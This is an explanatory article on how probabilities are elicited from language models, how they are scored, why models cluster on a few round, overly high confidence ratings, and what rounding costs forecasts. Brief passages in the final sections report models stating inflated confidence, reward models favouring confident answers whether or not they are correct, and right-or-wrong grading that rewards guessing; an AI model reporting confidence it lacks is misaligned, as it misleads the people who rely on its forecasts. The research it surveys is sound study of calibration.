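# Why language models struggle to give precise probabilities, and whether yes/no judgments are more reliable

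## How can a probability be read off a language model, and how is it scored?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and writes by making such predictions one after another. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People use them to forecast events, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by a given date, whether a bill will pass, or whether a team will win. A yes or no answer leaves out most of what a forecaster knows, so people usually ask for a probability. Models readily give one, but it tends to be a round number. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence in quiz answers from 0 to 100, and for every model just three values made up more than 78% of the ratings. There are other ways to get a probability from a model, and several ways to score it.

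### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. A token averages about four characters in English, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word from the text before it, as Anthropic's *Glossary* explains. At every step, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next, and these probabilities sum to one. Software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random in line with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Suppose a model must answer in one word whether a central bank will cut rates by 31 March, and it assigns 70% to "Yes" and 30% to "No". Over many runs, about seven answers in ten will be "Yes".

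A setting called temperature changes how likely each token is to be drawn. At temperature 1, the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which turns 70/30 into roughly 84/16. Close to 0, the most likely token is drawn almost every time. Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at 0.

After pretraining, developers train the model further, for example with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank alternative answers and training moves the model toward answers like the higher-ranked ones. The finished model's token probabilities therefore reflect people's preferences as well as patterns in the pretraining text. Many current models also write out a long chain of thought, which the user may not see, before they reply. The probability they then assign to "Yes"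 depends on that chain of thought as well as on the question, so it can differ a good deal between two runs.

### Six ways to get a probability

The table applies the main methods to the central-bank question. The replies are invented.

| Method | What the model has to answer | Reply | What one learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | With what probability will the bank cut by 31 March? | 0.7 | 70% |
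| Word | How likely is a cut by 31 March? | "Likely" | Whatever number one assigns to "likely" |
| Token probability | Will the bank cut by 31 March? Yes or No. | "Yes", to which the model assigned 0.72 | 72% |
| Yes-frequency | The same yes/no question, ten times | Seven "Yes", three "No" | 70% |
| Threshold questions | Is the chance of a cut above 60%? Above 75%? | "Yes", then "No" | Between 60% and 75% |
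| Pairwise comparison | Which is likelier, a cut by 31 March or a change of finance minister by then? | The cut | An order, without a number |

The simplest method, and the most common in forecasting studies, is to ask the model to state a probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) used a typical wording for questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about real future events. The researchers told the model that it was an expert predictor, asked for the probability that the answer was "Yes", and required a single decimal number between 0 and 1. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), the models made a yes/no prediction and rated the likelihood from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10 ("extremely likely"), and the researchers rescaled the rating to run from 0 to 1.

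When a model expresses a probability in words, the words must be converted to a number, since "likely" has no fixed value. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, list the usual ways to do this: a table of values that people have assigned to each phrase, a mapping fitted to a small set of past answers, or a second model that interprets the phrase in context. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests models by having them put a number from 0 to 100 into words and then turn the words back into a number, which should be close to the original.

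The token probability comes from inside the model. Some companies let programmers retrieve it as a "logprob", the logarithm of the probability, so a logprob of −0.33 means about 72%. It measures how likely the model is to write a certain token, which equals the chance of the event only if the token itself stands for the event. If a model writes "0.7" and assigned that token a probability of 0.99, its forecast is still 70%, and the 0.99 means that it was almost certain to write "0.7". *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) takes its title from this distinction. The second measure in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, an average over the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, also shows how settled the answer is.

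Many users cannot access token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and logprobs settings from any request that uses reasoning, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. Reasoning is also always on in Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out. The token-probability method is therefore largely limited to models with downloadable weights and smaller commercial models that can answer without reasoning.

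The yes-frequency can be measured without access to the model's internals by asking the same question repeatedly. If the model answers in one word at temperature 1, the share of "Yes" slowly approaches the token probability of "Yes" as the repeats add up. With a true share of 70%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points after ten repeats and still about 5 after a hundred. A human forecaster who put the chance of a cut at 70%, however, would answer "Yes" every time, since that is the better guess. The yes-frequency works as a probability only to the extent that a model does not behave like this.

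A threshold question is a yes/no question whose right answer depends on whether a probability exceeds a given level. The level may be stated or implied by the stakes. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, wrote versions that should all get the same answer: act if the probability is above 33%; act, given that a missed event is twice as bad as a false alarm; take a bet on the event at 2:1 odds. If p is the probability of the event, risking $1 to win $2 makes money on average when 2p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above one third. A single answer shows only which side of the threshold the probability is on. Asking the question at 10%, 20%, 30% and so on narrows the probability to the interval where the answers change from yes to no. This works only if the answers change once, and *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language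 Models* (2026), which infers beliefs this way, uses only the cases where they do.

A pairwise comparison gets the least information from a model. It shows which of two events the model ranks as more likely, but not how likely either one is, unless one has a known probability to compare the other against.

### Forecasts and confidence

All of these questions concern an event, but in most experiments on answer formats the model answers a quiz question and then rates its own answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), for example, prompts the model for an integer from 0 to 100 "based on how likely your answer is to be correct". Dai and Wang also use this design, with questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. A model's confidence is the probability it gives that its own answer is right, and a forecast is the probability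 it gives that a future event will happen.

Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event can behave differently. A quiz question already has an answer, so the doubt is about what the model knows, whereas nobody yet knows whether the bank will cut. The base rates also differ. The six models that Dai and Wang tested got between 68% and 81% of the answers right, so a habit of giving high ratings pointed in the right direction, but the ratings were too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79% of the answers that it rated 100. Forecasting questions may be mostly about things that will not happen, as when there is a question for every team in a league about whether it will win the title. It is also not always possible to convert one quantity into the other. "No, with 80% confidence" translates into a 20% chance of the event, but *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025)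 points out that low confidence in a "Yes" may signal indecision rather than a belief in "No". A format that improves confidence ratings might therefore improve forecasts too, but it still has to be tested on events.

### Scoring

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can change only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q, so the best strategy is to report an honest estimate. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Plain accuracy does not have this property, as an example from Yang and colleagues shows. An event has a 60% chance, Alice says 60%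 and Bob says 100%. Both predict that it will happen and are right 60% of the time, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

The Brier score also measures the losses from decisions based on a probability. Suppose many people will each act only if the probability exceeds a personal threshold t. A person who acts when the event doesn't happen incurs a loss of t, and a person who fails to act when it does happen incurs a loss of 1 − t. Integrating these losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives the Brier score. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* uses this identity to connect stated probabilities with threshold questions.

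Differences between models on this score look small. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called Prophet Arena from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. On 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025, five representative models scored between 0.184 (GPT-5) and 0.219 (Llama 4 Scout), and the market's prices scored 0.187. A change of answer format that improves the score by 0.01 is worth having when a leading model and a weak one differ by only 0.035.

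The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is also proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecast gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen, its Brier score is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and its log score is 4.6. If the forecast gives 100%, its log score is infinite.

Calibration means that events called 70% likely happen 70% of the time. To measure it, researchers sort the forecasts into bins, commonly ten of equal width, and find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and Dai and Wang caution that it becomes unreliable when a model uses only two or three values and most bins are empty.

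Discrimination is the ability to distinguish events that happen from those that do not. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Across all pairs of one event that happened and one that did not, AUROC is the fraction in which the event that happened had the higher probability, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose that seven of ten events happen, and compare three forecasters.

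| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 0.7 every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| Says 0.9 for the seven that happen, 0.1 for the other three | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Says 0.02 for the seven that happen, 0.01 for the other three | 0.68 | 0.67 | 2.74 | 1 |

The forecaster who always says 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone who needs to know which events to prepare for. The forecaster who says 0.9 and 0.1 is far more useful, despite being slightly too cautious, which raises ECE by 0.1. AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it measures only how the forecasts rank the events. The forecasts in the last row rank them perfectly, but a reader who took the numbers at face value would prepare for nothing.

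A decomposition that Yang and colleagues trace to Murphy (1973) explains the Brier column. The score is a calibration penalty, minus a credit for separating events that happen from those that don't, plus the unavoidable uncertainty of the questions, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The penalty uses squared gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, while ECE uses absolute gaps. Always saying 0.7 gives no penalty and no credit, so the score is 0.21. Saying 0.9 for events that happen and 0.1 for those that don't gives a penalty of 0.01 and the full credit of 0.21, so the score is 0.01.

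Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, but it can matter more than the Brier score to someone who stands to lose money. Yang and colleagues describe a forecaster who only ever says 0% or 100% and is almost always right. This forecaster has an excellent Brier score, but a gambler who believes the forecasts will stake everything each time and eventually lose it all.

### Three meanings of "more robust"

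The claim that yes/no judgments are more robust than stated probabilities could mean at least three things. One is that the judgments match outcomes more closely, which we can check by computing the scores above once the outcomes are known.

It could also mean they change less when someone repeats or rewords the question. Yang and colleagues tested this for stated probabilities on 100 events, using their standard prompt and three rewrites (one shorter, one longer and one written by another model). GPT-5's Brier score stayed between 0.159 and 0.165, and none of the five models' scores moved by more than about 0.01.

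Or it could mean that the answers are more consistent with the model's other answers. The chance of a cut by March and the chance of no cut by March should sum to 100%, and a cut by June cannot be less likely than a cut by March. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tests models with such complements and shifted thresholds, which doesn't require waiting for an outcome. A model's probabilities can also be checked against the bets it accepts. Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that puts an event at 60% but turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds, which is worth taking if the probability is above 33%.

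A model can do well in one of these senses and badly in another. If a model answered 50% to every question, its answers would be perfectly steady, and its probabilities for a cut and for no cut would always sum to 100%. But its Brier score would be 0.25, much worse than the scores of all five Prophet Arena models above.

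## How coarse are the numbers models give, and what does that cost a forecast?

A forecaster may give a round number because they rounded an estimate, such as 72% to 70%, or because they default to 95% whenever something seems likely. The second habit can hurt accuracy far more, and there is good evidence that language models have it, at least when they rate their own answers.

### How few values models use

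The most detailed count comes from Dai and Wang's experiment on confidence in quiz answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, 1,319 school mathematics problems and 817 questions about common misconceptions. They asked for an answer and then for an integer from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"), at temperature 0. The table shows their results, averaged over the three sets of questions.

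| Model | Commonest rating | Share of answers with that rating | Share with one of the top three ratings | Distinct values used | Answers right at the commonest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 21 | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 28 | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 19 | 83% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 24 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 17 | 79% |
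| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 15 | 71% |

No model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Between 89% and 97% of each model's ratings were multiples of five. That preference alone would still leave 21 values, yet at least 78% of all answers fell on just three.

The last column shows that the most common ratings were too high by 10 points for GPT-5.2 and by as much as 29 for Qwen3-30B. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 78% of all questions and on 79% of those it rated 100, so a rating of 100 was almost no help in telling whether a particular answer was right. Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, but so many right and wrong answers were tied at 100 that the AUROC could not exceed about 0.6, even if the lower ratings separated right from wrong perfectly. That makes the reported AUROC hard to believe, and less reliable than the paper's counts of values.

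Clustering also makes calibration harder to measure. For the same set of GPT-5.2 answers to the multiple-choice questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé found much the same in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), where models sorted texts into categories and rated their confidence in each label. On SST-2, a set of sentences to label as positive or negative, Qwen3-32B used only eight values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%. More than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. It used at most 12 values on any of the study's four datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern, and both models did so with reasoning on or off.

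When a model uses so few values, it is harder to accept its confident labels and send the rest to a person. On SST-2, setting aside the 23.6% of labels with the lowest ratings left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% required setting aside 39.7%, because a large block of labels shared a single rating and had to be set aside together. With finer scores that Merdjanovska and colleagues computed from token probabilities, setting aside 28.1% was enough.

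### From quiz answers to events

These counts all concern confidence. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, came closer to forecasting by asking how likely one everyday event is to follow from another, such as crops perishing from a drought. Their dataset, ProbCOPA, has 210 such items. Between 25 and 30 people rated each item on a slider from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each item 30 times.

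People's ratings peaked near the bottom, the middle and the top of the scale, with many in between. The models rarely gave a rating in the middle. GPT-5's ratings were the least extreme, but even they were seldom at the very center. When people thought an outcome very likely or very unlikely, the models' median ratings were close to theirs, but for items in between, the medians diverged. When a fresh group of people rated 30 of the items, their medians matched the original group's across the whole scale.

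People's ratings for each item formed a single cluster, so a human median of 50 does not seem to come from half the people saying 10 and the other half saying 90. But the clusters were wide in the middle of the scale, and people did not closely agree on a medium likelihood for any item. More reasoning did not bring the models' ratings closer to people's. Kamath and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort on a sample of 30 items and found no statistically significant change in any model's median rating.

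The items have no outcomes to check the ratings against, so the models' strong ratings could be more accurate than people's moderate ones. Extreme forecasts are also frequent on Prophet Arena, where events do have outcomes. Yang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 was almost always right there when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%. A weaker model was about as well calibrated as o3 in the middle of the scale but much worse at the extremes, which helps explain its worse Brier score.

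Nobody seems to have published a count of the distinct values that models use in live forecasts, either on ForecastBench or in the bot tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The quiz figures may not apply to these forecasts, since questions about things that mostly do not happen should produce many low numbers instead of high ones. It is unclear whether the low numbers would cluster as tightly.

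Models can write finer numbers when asked. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models a stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for the probability, to four decimal places, that its return would fall in a given range. One set of answers included 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighboring ranges and 0.8167 for the two combined. These equal 24, 23 and 49 sixtieths. The model had apparently counted how many of the 60 returns fell in each range, and miscounted, since 24 and 23 make 47. The extra decimals came from dividing by 60 and reflected no fine judgment about the stock.

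To measure such contradictions, Andrews and Sarkar calculated the profit per dollar staked that a gambler could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. A profit of 0.01 means that at least one probability would have to move by a percentage point to remove all the contradictions. Rounding to four decimals can account for a profit of at most 0.00005. GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, averaged 0.002, about 40 times that limit, and Mistral Small 3.2, the least consistent, averaged 0.199. Even rounding to the nearest five percentage points could explain only 0.025 of Mistral's average.

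### What rounding costs

Stating p when the true chance is q adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier score, as shown earlier. Saying 70% when the chance is 72% adds 0.02², or 0.0004. Rounding the true chance to the nearest multiple of five percentage points moves it by at most 2.5 points, which adds at most 0.025², or 0.000625. If the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average increase is a third of that maximum, about 0.0002.

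The same calculation works for coarser scales. In the table, the forecaster knows the true chance and reports the nearest permitted value.

| Permitted values | Largest cost in Brier score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 5 points | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| Multiples of 10 points | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |
| Midpoints of seven equal ranges | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Midpoints of three equal ranges | 0.028 | 0.009 |
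| 25% or 75% | 0.063 | 0.021 |
| 0% or 100% | 0.25 | 0.083 |

The last row is a yes/no answer scored as if it were a probability. When the true chance is 70%, the better answer is "Yes", which counts as 100% and worsens the expected score by 0.3² = 0.09, from 0.21 to 0.30.

The penalty grows with the square of the error, so a default rating far from the model's actual accuracy does much more harm than rounding. GPT-5.2's answers rated 95 were right 85% of the time, which adds a penalty of at least 0.01 per answer, sixteen times the most that rounding to five points can add. The 21-point gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro adds at least 0.044. The 29-point gap for Qwen3-30B adds at least 0.084, about the average penalty for a forecaster who knows the true chances but gives only 0% or 100%. Averaged over all the quiz answers, including those with other ratings, the most common rating alone adds about 0.004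 to GPT-5.2's score, 0.03 to Gemini's and 0.047 to Qwen3-30B's.

These losses are minimums, because a default number also lumps different cases together. Answers that are right 85% of the time may include some with a 70% chance of being right and others that are nearly certain. If their chances are spread evenly from 70% to 100%, rating them all 95 produces a loss of 0.0175. Of this, 0.01 comes from 95 being too high on average, and replacing every 95 with 85 would remove it. The other 0.0075 comes from using one number for the whole range. Removing it requires telling the cases apart, which is possible only if the model has some information that distinguishes them.

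How much these amounts matter depends on how good a model's forecasts are to begin with. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, without giving them news or search results. On questions that closed on or after June 30, 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always giving the overall frequency of "Yes" scored about 0.216, so the models' knowledge of individual questions improved their scores by 0.024 to 0.033. Rounding to five points would remove at most 2 or 3% of that improvement. An error of 10 points on every question would remove between 30% and 42% of it, and an error of 21 points would more than cancel it.

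Those errors were measured on quizzes and may be smaller in forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses of Metaculus data, has the nearest direct evidence. Recalibrating the bots' forecasts with a formula fitted to their past record improved their Brier score on yes/no questions by 0.016 on average. That is about 25 times the most that rounding to five points could worsen the score. The formula corrects any systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low, so only part of the gain may come from correcting the bots' overuse of certain numbers.

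### What human forecasters lose by rounding

The table of how much accuracy rounding loses assumes a forecaster who knows the true chance. Real forecasters have to estimate it, and the last digits of their estimates may be noise. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether they are in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes/no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. On average, they made their forecasts 76 days before a question closed.

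The researchers divided the probability scale into equal ranges, moved every forecast to the midpoint of its range, and measured how much the Brier score on each question got worse. A seven-range scale roughly matches the vocabulary that US intelligence analysts use, from "remote" to "almost certain". A three-range scale matches low, moderate and high confidence, and a two-range scale matches phrases like "we judge", which imply only that a claim is probably true. The table shows the average increase in the Brier score. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year.

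| Group | Average Brier score before rounding | Seven ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.189 | +0.5% | +6% | +15% |
| Groups with training | 0.136 | +3% | +18% | +49% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | +40% | +236% | +562% |

Better forecasters lost more. A few questions inflate the superforecasters' average losses; their median losses were 10%, 55% and 142%. The percentages are also large because good forecasters start from low scores. For an event with a 1% chance, the best possible expected score is 0.0099. Moving the forecast to 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven ranges, adds just under 0.004, but that is a 38% increase.

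Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many ranges each person's forecasts could be divided into before finer divisions made no statistically detectable difference. The average for superforecasters was 11.3 ranges, each about 9 percentage points wide. The true number may be higher, because the test was deliberately cautious and detects more detail in people who made more forecasts. Still, a model that used all 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100, and used them well, would be more precise than this test could confirm for the average superforecaster.

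People like round numbers too. In this tournament, 49% of forecasts were multiples of ten and 25% were other multiples of five. That preference is weaker than the one the models showed in Dai and Wang's quizzes, although the tasks were different. People also used the ends of the scale freely, with 19% of forecasts at exactly 0% or 100%.

For ordinary forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts sometimes helped. Moving every forecast below 14% or above 86% to the midpoint of its range made the average score 3.4% worse but the median score 0.5% better. Rounding probably helped because it corrected overconfidence. If someone says 99% and the true chance is 90%, moving the forecast to 93% cuts the squared error from 0.0081 to 0.0009. A coarser scale could also improve a model's score by pulling its most confident answers toward the middle.

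One limitation of the study is that everyone forecast in percentages and the researchers rounded their forecasts afterward. People who had to choose among seven phrases from the start might have thought about the questions differently.

### Rare events

Near the ends of the scale, a small error in percentage points can be a large error in relative terms. Suppose a factory has a 0.2% chance of flooding in a given year and a model puts it at 1%. The error adds only 0.000064 to the expected Brier score. It adds about 0.005 to the expected log score, raising it by about a third from the best achievable score of 0.014. An insurer using the model's figure would overestimate the expected loss fivefold. If a flood would cause $10 million of damage, the insurer would expect to lose $100,000 a year instead of $20,000.

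Multiples of five are too coarse for a flood with a 0.2% chance. The nearest one is 0%, which implies that insurance is worth nothing and incurs an infinite log-score penalty if the flood happens. The next is 5%, which makes the expected loss 25 times too high. Such errors show up slowly in a record of past forecasts, because even 1,000 separate risks of this kind would produce, on average, two floods if the true chance is 0.2% and ten if it is 1%.

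The human data show the same sensitivity. When Friedman and colleagues moved superforecasters' most extreme forecasts to the midpoints of their ranges, the median loss was 32% on the Brier score and 55% on the log score. For forecasters as a whole, the same change improved the median log score by 7.5%, because the log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The researchers had to replace every 0% and 100% with 1% and 99% before they could calculate log scores.

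Many builders of forecasting bots guard against confident mistakes by setting a minimum and maximum probability. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 47% of the top 15 prizewinners in Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament set such limits, compared with 29% of the lower half. A misread question or an outdated news story can lead a bot to make a wrong forecast with near certainty, and one such error can wipe out a season's gains. But a bot with a minimum of 2% would overstate the expected flood loss tenfold, and it would give the same 2% to an event a hundred times less likely.

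## Why do models keep to a few round numbers?

When a model rates its own answers, most of its ratings are multiples of five, and most are near the top of the scale. These two patterns may have different causes. There is good evidence that the training after pretraining pushes ratings up, and that the preference for round numbers already exists in the token probabilities, before the software picks a token. The reason for this preference is less clear. The most likely reason is that models learn from text in which people use round numbers, but nobody seems to have compared models' preferences with counts from their training text. Almost all of this evidence comes from quiz answers, not forecasts.

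### Picking the likeliest number

At temperature 0, a model writes its most likely number every time. Suppose it assigns 45% probability to "95", 35% to "90" and the other 20% to numbers in between. It will write "95" on every run, and the output won't show the other 55%. If this were the cause of round ratings, sampling at temperature 1 should produce some of the numbers in between.

Dai and Wang tried this with multiple-choice questions. Multiples of five made up 94% of GPT-5.2's ratings at temperature 0, 91% at 0.3 and 88% at 1. For Llama 4 Maverick, the share fell from 89% to 81%. The share would be about 21% if every integer from 0 to 100 were equally likely. They also examined Llama 4 Maverick's token probabilities at the point where it writes its rating. Multiples of five had 92% of the probability among the most likely tokens.

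Picking the most likely token therefore explains only a small part of the roundness. It does hide how a model splits its probability between, say, 90 and 95 on a particular question, but averaging over the number tokens could recover that information.

### A preference for particular numbers

A model may write "10%" more readily than "11%" simply because "10%" is more common in the text it learned from. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) mentioned this possibility in passing in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* but did not test it. It was one reason they had Google's PaLM 2 write out its forecasts, rather than reading them from the probabilities of number tokens.

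Dai and Wang came closer to testing this by asking for ratings on odd scales, such as 0–73 and 3–38. As on the usual scale, the lowest number meant no confidence and the highest certainty. A model that judged its confidence and then found the matching point on the scale would have no reason to favor multiples of five, which make up about a fifth of the integers in each range. The table shows how often the models chose them anyway.

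| Model | 0–100 | 0–97 | 0–73 | 3–38 | Ratings well outside 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | 89% | 77% | 58% | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 85% | 71% | 59% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90% | 88% | 75% | 62% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92% | 90% | 78% | 63% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% | 82% | 65% | 18% |
| Qwen3-30B | 95% | 93% | 83% | 68% | 21% |

The last column counts only ratings that fell outside the range by more than 5% of its width. On this scale, those are ratings of 0, 1, or 40 and above.

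On the 0–97 scale, Gemini could no longer answer 100, usually its most common rating, and 97 meant certainty instead. But 94% of its ratings were still multiples of five, so at most 6% can have been 97. It mostly replaced 100 with other round numbers. The preference seems to depend more on the numbers themselves than on their meaning on the scale. The scale still has some influence, since the share of round ratings fell as the ranges became more unusual.

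These results fit the idea that models favor common numbers, but they would look the same if models had picked up people's general habit of rounding, which is strong even among practiced forecasters. Dai and Wang also support the frequency explanation with a correlation of 0.93, in Llama 4 Maverick, between the probability on round-number tokens and the share of ratings that were round. But a model writes the tokens to which it assigns the most probability, so the two should be correlated whatever the cause. A better test would count how often each number appears in statements of confidence in the training text and check whether a model's preferences follow the counts. This is feasible for OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public.

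Frequency alone also doesn't easily explain why models have different favorite numbers, since their training texts presumably overlap a good deal. Even the two Qwen3 models differ. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found a similar pattern in six leading models. Ratings depended mostly on which model gave them, with average confidence differing widely and reliably between models. In five of the six, answers with higher ratings were no more likely to be right.

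Models may also favor low numbers when they forecast. Pratt and colleagues had PaLM 2 forecast 78 events from a prediction market inside Google, and its average forecast was 25%. They then reworded each question to ask whether the event would not happen. To be consistent, the average should have been 75%, but it was 60%.

### Writing a number digit by digit

Some models write a two-digit number as two tokens. Google's Gemma 3, for example, writes 95 as a 9 followed by a 5, and its choice of the second digit depends on the first (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*). Such a model would write 73% and 0.73 as follows.

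| Step | "73%" | "0.73" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, which leaves 70 to 79, or 7 itself | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | The decimal point |
| 3 | The percent sign | 7, which leaves 0.70 to 0.79 |
| 4 | | 3, or nothing, which makes the answer 0.7 |

When a model writes a number one digit at a time, it cannot change the first digit after writing it. Suppose it assigns a 40% probability to 69 and 20% each to 71, 73 and 76. The most likely number is 69, but the first digit is more likely to be 7 (60%) than 6 (40%). At temperature 0, the model therefore writes 7 and can no longer produce 69.

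Writing a number one digit at a time can distort an estimate, but it does not favor round numbers, because 73 is as easy to reach as 75. It would favor them only if 0 and 5 were the most likely digits after a 7, which would itself need explaining. Decimals can also lead to round numbers, because a model can stop at "0.7", whereas stopping after the 7 in "73%" would mean 7%. Decimals should therefore produce more multiples of ten than percentages do, but this is still a guess.

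Models can cluster on round numbers even when their tokenizers don't split numbers into digits. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, has a single token for each two-digit number and still clusters. Splitting also doesn't prevent a model from giving more precise numbers, as the four-decimal answers in Andrews and Sarkar's stock experiment show. It probably affects which number a model gives more than how round that number is.

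### Numbers without outcomes

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "I'm 85% sure the bridge opened in 1932." During pretraining, the penalty for the number depends only on the probability that the model gave to "85". Putting probability on "84" reduces the penalty no more than putting it on "12", although 84 is much closer to 85. The penalty also doesn't depend on when the bridge actually opened. The model therefore learns which numbers people write in such sentences, and it learns the difference between 85 and 90 only to the extent that people use them differently. Some texts, such as records of weather forecasts, do pair many probabilities with outcomes, but they are presumably a tiny share of the training data.

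*ConfTuner* (2025) observes that developers do not explicitly train models to state their confidence. It replaces the usual training penalty with a version of the Brier score for number tokens. With this score, a model that gets a certain kind of question right two times in three does best by writing 67%.

Similar training can help a great deal. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the correlation between models' confidence and their accuracy rose from almost zero (0.04) before training to 0.73 after it. But the first figure came from numbers the models wrote, and the second from a formula applied to their activations, the internal values a model computes as it processes text. The change of method may account for part of the gain.

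It is also hard to train a model to use a wider range of numbers. Reinforcement learning only rewards numbers the model outputs, so a model that never outputs 70 cannot learn that 70 would have received a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this problem in reasoning models and proposes training them on a wider spread of ratings first, with targets based on the model's own repeated attempts at each question. This improved calibration and discrimination in tests on 16 benchmarks.

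These successes show that models can learn better habits, but they do not prove that a shortage of outcomes in the training text caused the bad ones. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) looked for the cause in the training text. For each quiz answer, they retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. They then estimated which documents had more influence on the reply by comparing how training on each document and training on the reply would change the model.

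In OLMo2-13B, the documents about the subject won only about 44% of the comparisons, so text that merely resembled a statement of confidence had slightly more influence. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, the documents about the subject won about 59%. Xia and colleagues suggest that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. The evidence for this is weak, since the two closely related models gave opposite results.

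### Rewards for sounding sure

Later training can also push models toward high numbers. People who rank answers may prefer the ones that sound sure. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate these rankings, then use its scores to train the main model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier research in which reward models often gave higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they were correct.

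Right-or-wrong grading has a different flaw. If a model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing always scores better. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that such grading often makes calibration worse, and adds a Brier penalty to the reward. If the answer has a chance q of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is then q² − (p − q)². This is highest when p equals q, and an answer more likely to be right still gets a higher expected reward.

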